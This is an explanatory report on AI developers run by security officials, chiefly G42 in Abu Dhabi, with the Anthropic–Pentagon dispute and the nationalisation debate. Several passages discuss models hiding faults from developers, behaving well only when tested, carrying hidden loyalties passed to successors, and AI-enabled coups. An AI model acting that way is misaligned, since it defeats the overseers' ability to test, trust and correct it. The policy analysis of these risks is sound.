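# Safety governance inside AI developers controlled by security establishments

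## Which AI developers do security officials run?

A security-controlled AI developer is an organisation that builds AI models and in which serving security officials or a security agency make the final decisions. They can control the developer by owning it, chairing its board or commanding it directly. The security establishment is the part of a state that runs its intelligence services, armed forces and national security policy. The clearest public example of such a developer is G42, an AI and cloud computing group in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser.

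Most leading AI companies look different. Private shareholders own them, and the state deals with them from outside, as a regulator and a customer. The difference matters for safety governance, meaning the rules, roles and checks that decide whether an AI system is safe enough to build, use or release. Safety governance has four main parts:

- internal rules, which set out what a developer requires of itself before it trains, uses or releases a model;
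- whistleblowing, in which an insider reports danger or wrongdoing, inside the organisation or outside it;
- disclosure, or what the developer tells the public about its models and their risks;
- external evaluation, the testing or auditing of a model or its developer by people the developer does not employ.

### The Seoul commitments

The closest thing to a common standard is a set of voluntary pledges that the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The sixteen initial signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi. Each promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

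A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for testing its models for dangerous capabilities and responding if it finds them. The developer names capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and sets a threshold for each. If tests show that a model crosses one, the developer has committed to a response, which may be tighter security around the model, limits on who can use it, or a halt. OpenAI, for instance, has thresholds for cyberattack, biology and chemistry, and AI that improves itself, and crossing them triggers stronger controls, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below their own thresholds.

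Nobody enforces these pledges, and each company sets its own thresholds. Companies may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but they should still share those details with trusted parties, including their home governments. The home government is an outside reader for OpenAI or Anthropic, but G42's includes the company's own chairman, so a confidential report to the state might go to the man who had already approved it.

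### Three tests of control

State money in an AI company does not by itself make the company security-controlled. A sovereign wealth fund may hold shares purely for the return, and a science ministry may pay for a laboratory without any general or spy chief having a say in it. Three questions help to sort the cases:

1. Who owns the developer?
2. Who appoints and dismisses its leadership?
3. Who can overrule a safety decision?

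The most important question is who has the final word on safety recommendations. Suppose a developer's testers find that a new model can help an amateur attack a power grid, and they recommend delaying its release. If a serving security official decides whether to accept that recommendation, the developer is security-controlled, whatever its legal form. The question is also the hardest to answer from outside, because companies announce their directors but seldom publish their internal disputes. Ownership and appointments are therefore often the best available evidence of who has the final word.

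Security officials run a developer only if they have ongoing power to overrule it. A regulator who blocks one product overrules the company once, but the company still makes the next decision.

### G42

Tahnoon is a son of the UAE's founder and a younger brother of its president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed. He became national security adviser by federal decree in 2016, and his brother made him deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi in 2023, according to Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* He also chairs the country's largest bank, several holding companies and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund with assets estimated at more than $1 trillion. His security brief covers food, energy and "technological sovereignty" as well as conventional threats.

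The public evidence on G42's ownership is imprecise. Middle East Eye writes that Tahnoon "controls" the company, which implies a controlling stake but doesn't give its size. Several outsiders hold smaller shares, including the American investment firm Silver Lake, which put in about $800 million in 2021, and Microsoft, which announced a $1.5 billion investment in April 2024. The Abu Dhabi Media Office, the emirate's press service, calls Microsoft a "minority shareholder".

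G42's ownership may change. In July, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors (*«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين*, 2026). In September, Al Bayan cited Bloomberg in reporting that G42 was in exploratory talks to raise billions of dollars (*«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات*, 2026).

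G42 has a strong reason to become a US company. In July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, allowed UAE government agencies and two Emirati AI companies to receive advanced AI chips without a licence. A note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*, identifies the companies as G42 and its subsidiary Core42. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), requires both to become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. Moving to the United States would bring G42 under different laws, but neither the move nor a sale of minority stakes would automatically change its chairman.

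The same rule shows that a company's legal status is a poor guide to who controls it. The bureau's blanket approval for UAE government agencies does not cover government-owned corporations, and the bureau approved G42 separately as a commercial company. US export law therefore treats G42 as a business, although the official who heads it also directs national security policy.

The appointment test gives a clearer result. Tahnoon chaired the board's year-end meeting for 2025, and the Abu Dhabi Media Office named six other participants:

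- Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund;
- Jassem Al Zaabi, a senior Abu Dhabi finance official;
- Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive;
- Brad Smith, Microsoft's president;
- Egon Durban of Silver Lake;
- Martin Edelman, an American lawyer.

Microsoft has one voice among the seven people named. Smith can ask questions, object and resign, and his resignation would embarrass G42, which depends on American goodwill. But the other directors can outvote him, and nothing in the public description of the board gives Microsoft a veto over safety matters. Microsoft's practical influence may come instead from operating facilities, since an operator can refuse to run certain things in them. In late 2024 the US government reportedly approved exports of advanced chips to the UAE for a facility that Microsoft operates, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI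 Ambitions*, a paper by four American scholars who toured a G42 data centre and interviewed Emirati officials.

Abu Dhabi's AI policy body is not much of a counterweight either. Tahnoon also chairs the emirate's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which develops and carries out policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment. In March 2024 the council, G42 and Mubadala created MGX, an AI investment company that Tahnoon chairs too. Mubadala, Al Mubarak's fund, is therefore a business partner of G42, on whose board he sits. The CSIS scholars describe the relationship between G42's leaders and the government as "deeply interwoven". If a G42 engineer thought a model was too dangerous to release and took the concern to the council, they would be appealing to a body with the same chairman as G42.

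Public accounts of G42 describe no case in which Tahnoon overruled a safety decision. The best evidence about who makes decisions there comes from a dispute over Chinese equipment. US officials feared that American technology would leak to China through G42, which had invested in Chinese companies and filled its data centres with hardware from the Chinese company Huawei. G42 then sold the investments and removed the hardware. One of its representatives told the CSIS scholars that the discarded equipment had been worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, although another admitted that much of it had already lost value.

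In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal published an investigation into how this came about, and other outlets' accounts all rely on it. NoonPost writes that the director of the CIA sent an officer named Jonathan Gannon to Abu Dhabi in 2023, under diplomatic cover, to assess G42 and its chairman. According to Outlook India, Gannon began by surveilling the company and ended by advising Tahnoon on what it had to change to win Washington's trust. A senior US export official then toured G42's headquarters and came away satisfied.

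The Journal's story, which is about an American service and a foreign company, suggests that when a foreign government wanted a costly change at G42, the chairman was the person to persuade. That change concerned where the hardware came from and who could access it. It is a reasonable guess that a dispute over a dangerous model would go the same way. The story does not establish that Emirati intelligence officers direct G42's work.

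Other evidence of ties to Emirati intelligence is also second-hand. The CSIS scholars cite a Wired article about DarkMatter, a state-controlled firm that carried out hacking and mass surveillance against journalists and human rights activists. DarkMatter dissolved after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of it. Minority staff of the US Senate Banking Committee have written that American intelligence agencies warned about G42 and Xiao. The Jerusalem Post reports that G42 also has a joint venture with the Israeli arms maker Rafael to develop AI and big-data products, but this is weak evidence of control because many civilian companies have defence partners.

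G42 meets the appointment test according to official evidence and the ownership test according to press reports. The conclusion about the power to overrule is inferred from the positions Tahnoon holds. This is weaker evidence than one would like for the leading case, but there is much less for any other developer.

### Other candidates

The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon language models, is a possible case of a developer run by security officials. It belongs to the Abu Dhabi government. Faisal Al Bannai has led the government council above the institute and has also chaired EDGE, the emirate's defence group. His two posts are a reason for suspicion, but they do not show that EDGE or any security agency decides which Falcon models the institute releases.

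Chinese defence-electronics groups, Chinese military universities and Russian state defence firms are harder to classify. Any organisation under military command would meet the definition once it trained its own model, because officers would have the final say over it. But it is hard to find out what these organisations build, how capable it is and who approves it. For state-owned arms companies, it is also unclear whether generals or economic ministries are in charge. Without evidence on these points, a list of possible cases would be of little use.

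The federal government owns the US nuclear weapons laboratories, and contractors operate them for the agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal. Formally, this comes close to control by a security establishment, but a laboratory that uses AI for weapons science is not necessarily an AI developer in the same sense as G42 or OpenAI. The laboratories are more useful as a comparison, since they have decades of experience with secret and hazardous work.

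On present evidence, China's commercial AI companies do not belong on the list. The Cairo Review argues that the Chinese state has less need to seize private companies because it can already steer them through cybersecurity reviews, compulsory registration of models, procurement, the allocation of computing power and Communist Party channels. Seizure would also be risky, because a nationalised laboratory could lose its best researchers and fall behind. The article therefore calls the common assumption in Washington that Beijing could take the companies over at will partly true but mostly misleading. On this account, private owners keep the companies and appoint the managers, while officials can press the companies on any particular decision. Anyone who considers such pressure a standing veto would classify these companies differently, and the public evidence is too weak to settle the question.

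G42 is the only well-documented case, though a handful of others are plausible and more are presumably secret. Any general claim about how security-controlled developers behave is therefore based on very few examples and must also draw on comparisons with other industries.

### From regulation to ownership

Many arrangements lie between a fully private company and one that a spy chief runs. The Cairo Review describes the American range as a series of stages. In the mildest, companies only report their safety tests, large computing clusters and accidents to the state. Next, officials gain a say over particular decisions, such as who may use a model with dangerous hacking skills. Then the state becomes such a large customer that companies run classified projects and reserve capacity for it. Formal nationalisation comes last, and probably only after a crisis.

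Two US executive orders have moved the country along this range without putting an official in charge of a company. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. A 2026 order from the Trump administration rejected licensing but created a voluntary way for companies to give officials access to models before release.

A harder case followed in June 2026, when the government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic, because officials believed someone had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The state had interfered with a release that the developer judged safe, which is very close to what the third test covers. The Cairo Review concludes that cloud providers, intelligence agencies and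 the White House seem to have improvised the decision, and that it remains unclear who has the authority to make the next one. One improvised intervention does not amount to standing control, though a few more might.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Procurement pressure is further along the range, and the best example is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude models in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

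In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this chronology from the appeals court's opinion.

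The response went beyond cancelling a contract. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

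Even so, the Pentagon did not control Anthropic. It owned no part of the company and could not dismiss Amodei, and the company kept its two prohibitions. But the Pentagon could make them very expensive to keep. A company with less money or a more nervous board might well have given way, and the department would then have changed a safety rule without owning any shares.

The courts have split over whether the pressure was lawful. Hegseth made designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them separately. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation in August 2026, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026)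 described the record supporting the government's actions as "slim".

The government did better in Washington, where the appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing financial harm to "a single private company" against interference with military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He also wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down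 unexpectedly" during military operations.

Anthropic defended its limits partly on safety grounds, saying that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon regarded the same limits as a threat to its operations, and the majority found that view reasonable. If that finding stands, other developers that sell to the military may have their own safety restrictions treated as a security risk.

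The ruling may not stand. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) treated the request as still open and thought the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

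Some people have concluded that the military should stop depending on private developers. Dees (2026), in *A retired general’s warning*, complains that the Pentagon buys access to AI capabilities "but it does not control them". Dees, a former US Army major general, wants the government to invest in open-source models that it can audit and deploy without a company's permission, and he suggests that the government might lead the development itself. If the Pentagon did so in its own laboratories, the United States would have a security-controlled developer by any of the three tests. In June 2026, Trump voiced interest in public shareholdings in the leading AI companies. A shareholding would make the state a part-owner, but whether security officials controlled the company would depend largely on the size of the stake and on which department cast the votes.

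## Why might security control make AI development safer or riskier?

If the Pentagon built its own models, or the US government bought stakes in the companies that do, different people would decide what counts as safe enough. Writers on AI policy disagree about whether those people would decide better. Most of these writers discuss a hypothetical American project and often compare it to the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. A few months later the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026).

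Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for a government-run AI project in *IV. The Project*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He called this mainly a prediction, but he also argued that the alternatives were worse.

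Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the AI Futures Project, takes nearly the opposite view in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

### Secrecy, state ownership and military purpose

The Manhattan Project was secret, state-owned and had a military purpose. People who take it as their model tend to assume these features go together, but an AI developer can have any one of them without the others.

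Kokotajlo worries about secrecy even at an ordinary company. He guesses that a leading company usually has a new capability for three to nine months before telling the public. He expects companies to wait longer once they reach AGI, because their leaders will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown. In his account, the company then brings in the White House to protect itself, because a president who already supports the project is likely to see a whistleblower as a traitor.

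A state could own an AI company without keeping its work secret or giving it to the military. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) bases the case for nationalisation on distrust of the "oligarchs" who own the companies now. That argument would apply equally to a nationalised company that published all its safety tests.

Private companies can do military work. Boeing and Lockheed Martin build weapons under contract, and Aschenbrenner expects the AI project to resemble that arrangement more than literal nationalisation. Anthropic's models supported military operations while the company kept its own limits on their use.

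In the preprint *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that even open-weights models can serve state control, because a government with its own copy can run the model on its own terms and no supplier can take it away. Grogan also predicts that classified AI for national security will split permanently from commercial AI, and that outsiders will be unable to see or measure it. This is one author's forecast, but secrecy would matter most in that setting.

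G42 is a commercial business with outside directors, so arguments that depend on secrecy apply to it only to the extent that it keeps its best models and its test results private. Arguments about merging all of a country's AI developers into one, which make up much of the American debate, apply even less.

### Theft of model weights

The strongest argument for security control is that it could help prevent theft. A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. Aschenbrenner argues that once models become decisive in war, Chinese intelligence will make stealing them a top priority, and no private company will be able to stop it. After a theft, the developer's own precautions hardly matter, because the thief decides how carefully to use the model. The developer also loses its lead, and therefore time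 it could have spent on safety.

He thinks only the government can provide the necessary defences. Officials would guard the data centres, vet and monitor the researchers, make them work in rooms built for secret material, and limit their freedom to leave.

Some evidence suggests that AI companies' own security is inadequate. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. When Belfield wrote, in September 2024, no AI company had reached level three, at which a developer can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping a hostile state takes level four or five, and Belfield thinks companies may need help from their own countries' intelligence agencies to get there. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading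 American AI laboratory, but that a national project would also be hard to set up and secure.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, questions whether a merged project would have fewer models stolen. Such a project would give spies fewer systems to break into and could draw on the best government security. But it would also be a more attractive target, and it might provoke attacks before its defences were ready. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller companies combined.

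Forethought's strongest objection to security control is that the government could provide or require strong security at several private companies without running any of them. An agency can guard a company's model weights without deciding when the company releases its models. Aschenbrenner thinks the difference would hardly matter in practice, because a company under heavy security restrictions would be part of the defence effort even if it stayed nominally private. That may be true of the researchers' daily lives, but it leaves open who would make the final decision on a safety recommendation.

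The argument also assumes that the security officials in charge are the ones preventing leaks. In G42's case, American officials doubted it.

### Pressure to move fast

Belfield lists competition, shareholders and limited cash as reasons for companies to hurry, and adds that a company does not pay for all the harm its products do to others. A government can fund research without a product to sell, so it can in principle move more slowly.

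Aschenbrenner argues that a developer a year ahead of its rivals can use a few months to fix safety problems and still finish first. A single project could decide to slow down without the agreement that competing companies would need. If this is right, we should expect a security-controlled developer to wait longer between finishing a model and releasing it, especially after bad test results.

But a state that builds AI to beat another state has its own reason to hurry. Forethought argues that if the US government merged its AI projects to get ahead of China, officials might find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a comfortable lead. China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

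*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related criticism using securitisation theory, which studies how people turn an issue into a security matter by the way they talk about it. It argues that Aschenbrenner puts national security above everything else, doesn't properly consider a pause and is too pessimistic about international cooperation.

Aschenbrenner can reply that the rivalry exists whether or not the state takes over, and that a bigger lead allows more caution. Forethought accepts this logic and notes that speeding up American development could reduce racing later, but it doubts that a merger would enlarge the lead. Pooling chips would speed up the work, but bureaucracy and a loss of new ideas would slow it down, and China might accelerate too. Competition between companies also has some safety benefits, because rivals inspect one another's models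 and publish safety research to look responsible.

A security agency might never sell a model but still use it for hacking, intelligence or weapons design, where a fault could do great harm. Military rivalry would speed up those uses even without customers. Much of this debate equates restraint with holding back a public release, but any test of the argument has to count internal use as well.

A developer chaired by a security official can still face commercial pressure. G42, for example, has customers and outside investors, so it may face commercial and security pressure at the same time.

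### The power to stop

Aschenbrenner imagines a project whose leaders must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months because safety tests were ambiguous, even though intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He wants a "sane chain of command" to make that decision, not "random CEOs" or a nonprofit's board. He writes that AI companies' own governance arrangements "collapsed the first time they were tested". He is probably referring to OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within days. An official with formal command can order a halt without consulting investors and has the state's authority to enforce it.

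A security official who controls an AI developer can overrule everyone who asks for a halt. Safety regulators usually rank below the people who run a country's security services and may not be allowed to see the relevant documents. In Abu Dhabi, Tahnoon also heads the AI policy body.

Nuclear weapons are a contested precedent for putting one person in command. The US president alone can order a nuclear launch. Gibbons compares this with the power of company chiefs such as Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei to release a model, and considers it dangerous in both cases to give one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and in polls, most Americans say they are uncomfortable with sole authority. Some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch.

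Aschenbrenner argues that the institutions around the commander make the command safe. He points to the constitution, the courts and generals who would refuse an illegal order. He also suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, and he does not want the project to be hidden from Congress as the Manhattan Project was.

This answer has some force in the United States, so far as those institutions can see into a classified programme. It has much less force in the UAE, where Tahnoon's brother is president and no elected legislature has comparable powers. Without outside checks, relying on a sane chain of command means trusting whoever is at the top.

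A lasting halt that set the developer back would be the best evidence for the argument, while a long record in which no outside body ever reversed the chief's decision would be the best evidence against it.

### Who is left to notice mistakes

Kokotajlo estimates that only a few dozen people in a secret AGI project would be responsible for checking whether the newest models were trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and choose which concerns to act on. These decision-makers would hesitate to consult outside experts, because each one could leak information. The president could not judge the technical case alone. Those in charge would also have a motive to believe that they had not been taking huge risks.

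Kokotajlo thinks AI makes these ordinary weaknesses worse. Most faults in a model remain until someone finds them, but some could lead a very capable model to hide the problem from its developers. One such fault might be enough to cause a catastrophe. He concludes that the most likely outcome is an AI that its makers believe is safe but that has goals they did not intend.

Kokotajlo used to object that openness helps rivals, because he thought announcing progress would make them race harder. He now believes that they are already going nearly as fast as they can, and that China will find out anyway. He writes that the Manhattan Project's leaders kept their secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. This argument is stronger for China than for smaller companies or terrorist groups, which are worse at spying and might learn something from an announcement.

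He proposes a compromise that deals with part of that problem. Developers would keep the weights secret, but the public would know what the latest systems can do, and outside scientists would study those systems and criticise the developers' reasons for calling them safe. This narrows his disagreement with Aschenbrenner a good deal, because both men want to keep the weights secret. Some test results are dangerous in themselves, such as a workable recipe for a pathogen. A finding that a model lies to its testers would help a thief far less, and other developers need to know about it.

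Officials who can classify results may hide embarrassing ones along with dangerous ones. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that companies keep the details of their models secret while armed forces classify how they use those models. Independent experts then struggle to examine either. If secrecy hides failures this way, the public should learn of accidents at security-controlled developers more often from leaks than from the developers' own reports.

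Aschenbrenner's best argument for a small group is that it can act quickly. He argues that in a crisis that changes every week, officials could not wait for careful evaluations and standards to pass through a bureaucracy. But he admits that he is "not confident that a government project would be competent". Slow outside criticism may still be more useful than a fast decision if the small group has missed a fault.

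### Military experience and military standards

Armed forces and nuclear agencies have handled lethal technology for decades and use formal methods to judge whether it is safe enough. Khlaaf and Myers West trace much of this tradition to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power. In Starr's scheme, engineers estimate how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do. Society then decides through democratic institutions how much of that risk to accept.

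A system may have to meet a numerical limit on how often its safety functions fail. One common scale has four levels. The lowest lets a safety function fail up to one time in ten when it is needed, and the highest up to one time in ten thousand. The engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system meets its limit in one particular use.

Khlaaf and Myers West find the AI companies' frontier safety frameworks vague by comparison. Some contain promises that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but don't define the term or state how small the chance must be. If military experience makes a difference, security-controlled developers will probably set numerical limits on risk and test each use separately, much as aviation regulators certify a specific aircraft design.

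The same paper gives reasons to doubt that they will. Its central claim is that talk of an arms race with China leads people to accept weaker standards in order to adopt AI quickly. The US Defense Department created Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate AI models for military use. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, the task force looked at models' general capabilities instead of following established defence practice, and the department then moved on to a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They also criticise the Israeli military for using AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted messages in Gaza to help identify targets, even though such models are known to perform poorly in Arabic.

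The paper mainly blames AI companies and "AI safety" organisations for the weaker standards and urges military officials to defend the old ones, so it does not support a simple case against military control. On this account, a military developer that felt no need to win a race might be quite careful. Starr was more suspicious of the military, and observed that autocracies and military organisations put the regime's welfare ahead of the risk to individuals.

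Khlaaf and Myers West also dismiss much of the concern about dangerous AI capabilities as speculation. That position has become harder to defend since the US government restricted access to Fable 5.

The older methods are also limited, because they work best when engineers understand how a system fails. Kokotajlo compares AI with SpaceX's rockets, which kept blowing up in test flights even though the company could simulate them with well-understood physics. Nobody has equivalent laws for predicting what goals a neural network will learn. Testers also can't reliably measure the failure rate of a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

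### Using AI to seize power

The most extreme worry is that a developer's leaders could use its models to take over the state. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, and those people can refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how AI could remove this obstacle:

- **Open loyalty.** Leaders replace staff or soldiers with AI systems that obey one person.
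- **Hidden loyalty.** Someone trains a model to serve them secretly, and the model passes the loyalty on when it helps to build its successors.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people keep the most powerful models for themselves and use them for strategy, hacking and weapons design.

Security control would make it easier for heads of state and military leaders to obtain exclusive access to advanced AI. They could demand it on national security grounds, and employees would find it hard to stop them. Forethought therefore advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. The argument depends on AI being far more capable than it was in April 2025, when Forethought published it.

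Aschenbrenner uses the same danger to argue for state control. He thinks the heads of private AI companies might become able to overthrow the US government. He says the armed forces could already seize power, but laws and norms restrain them. Forethought agrees about the companies, and considers their executives the most likely people to plant hidden loyalties.

The disagreement depends on whether the restraints on armies would survive automation. Aschenbrenner relies partly on generals refusing illegal orders, but Forethought argues that AI could replace the people who refuse. Aschenbrenner would need to show that engineers can build military AI that refuses unlawful orders and that commanders would accept it. The Pentagon's fear that Claude might refuse tasks suggests that commanders might not.

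At G42, whose chairman already belongs to the ruling family, the nearest equivalent to a coup is that powerful AI could make the existing rulers harder to restrain. Forethought thinks its account of the danger also applies to autocracies, but it designed its remedies for democracies.

### Compared with what?

Nearly all these arguments compare a government project with private companies, and the answer depends heavily on what those companies are assumed to be like. Aschenbrenner assumes hurried start-ups with poor security, while Forethought assumes companies under sensible regulation, with government help against spies. Each compares a fairly good version of one arrangement with a worse version of the other.

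Belfield tries to be more systematic, ranking three kinds of Western project on seven qualities. A national project ranks first for security and above private companies for safety and legitimacy. It ranks last for peacefulness, avoiding hostile competition and resisting misuse by its own leaders. A project run by the United States with allied governments and companies ranks first for everything except security and feasibility. The ranks are Belfield's own judgements, presented as a contribution to an open debate.

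Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favour an international halt to frontier AI development over development by either the state or companies. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects near-term superintelligence to escape human control by default. They rate that risk as equally high for a US national project and for lightly regulated companies. They think a national project would carry less risk of misuse by outsiders but more risk of war and lasting authoritarian rule. They rate a halt as low-risk on everything except lasting authoritarian rule, where they rate it as medium, but they concede that it would be difficult to achieve.

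Forethought concludes, with a great deal of uncertainty, that a single Western project is "probably net bad". It says it could be wrong if only a central project could be secure enough, or if regulation would fail to stop companies from racing. Its researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, and they acknowledge that someone who thought the risk was much higher might weigh things differently. Barnett and Scher think the risk is much higher but still oppose a national project.

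Forethought also thinks that how well projects are designed matters more than how many there are. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) accepts that the private sector may be unable to make powerful AI safe, but warns that a careless government project could do more damage than the status quo.

The American baseline of an independent start-up is a poor fit for Abu Dhabi. If Tahnoon left G42, its next chairman might well come from a state investment fund or another branch of the government. A fairer comparison for G42 may be an ordinary state-owned company without a security official in charge.

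### Predictions

Secrecy makes some of these arguments hard to test. A developer that reports no thefts or accidents may have had none, or may have hidden them. Visible decisions that require a developer to give something up, such as cancelling a release, are better evidence than an absence of reported incidents. The table compares security-controlled developers with private developers of similar models, and its last column lists the feature that each argument mainly depends on.

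| Argument | What should happen if it is right | Main feature |
|---|---|---|
| **Safer:** better protection of weights | Spies and criminals steal fewer models | Secrecy |
| **Safer:** less commercial pressure | Bad test results lead to longer delays before release or internal use | State ownership |
| **Safer:** power to order a halt | Leaders stop projects on safety grounds, at real cost, and the halt lasts | State ownership or command |
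| **Safer:** experience with hazards | Developers set numerical limits on failure and test each use separately | Military purpose |
| **Riskier:** few people to spot errors | Serious faults go unnoticed for longer | Secrecy |
| **Riskier:** rivalry between states | Developers cut testing short when a rival advances | Military purpose |
| **Riskier:** no senior regulator | No outside body reverses a decision by the developer's chief | State ownership or command |
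| **Riskier:** hidden failures | Accidents become public through leaks more often than through official reports | Secrecy |
| **Riskier:** seizure of power | A few leaders gain unmonitored access to the strongest models | Secrecy and state command |

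## What safety rules do these developers set for themselves?

G42 is the only security-controlled developer known to have published a frontier safety framework. It released the document on 6 February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit that the Seoul signatories had accepted as their deadline. G42 wrote it with help from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), which followed in October, describes the committees that apply the rules.

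The written rules are fairly good by industry standards. But the committees get their authority from G42's chief executive, who reports to a board chaired by the UAE's national security adviser.

### What counts as dangerous

G42 sets thresholds for a model's ability to help make biological weapons and to carry out cyberattacks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, revised December 2025), which compares companies' frameworks, quotes both thresholds. A model crosses the biological threshold if it enables someone with "only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon, or if it helps to design new weapons that could do substantially more damage. It crosses the cyber threshold if it can automate powerful attacks "in a way that could cause critical damage".

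Neither threshold contains a number, so G42's testers must decide what counts as critical damage. Magic, a small American developer, uses a number in one of its cyber thresholds, which is a tenfold fall in the cost to an expert attacker of finding a new software flaw or breaking critical infrastructure. One argument for security control is that people with military experience will set numerical limits on risk. G42's thresholds don't support that argument, but G42 is a commercial company, so they are weak evidence about the effect of military experience.

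G42 also admits that researchers know less about testing biological design tools, specialised models for tasks such as designing proteins. It promises only to develop measures for these tools over time.

G42 has described its framework's coverage inconsistently. It claimed in its PR Newswire press release, and again in the October report, that it also had thresholds for "autonomous decision-making risks". But the framework lists only the two abilities, and G42's web summary lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as possible future additions. Anyone who relied on the press release would think G42 had set a limit on what its models can do by themselves.

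G42's framework, like Meta's, covers only weapons and cyberattacks. METR lists twelve companies with safety frameworks, and eight of them include AI that automates AI research, AI that escapes its developers' control, or both. Daniel Kokotajlo's main fear about secret projects was an AI with goals that its makers did not intend, and G42 has no threshold for that.

### How G42 tests a model

G42 starts with a low-effort check, running a new model on public and in-house benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. If the model does worse on the relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that is definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too.

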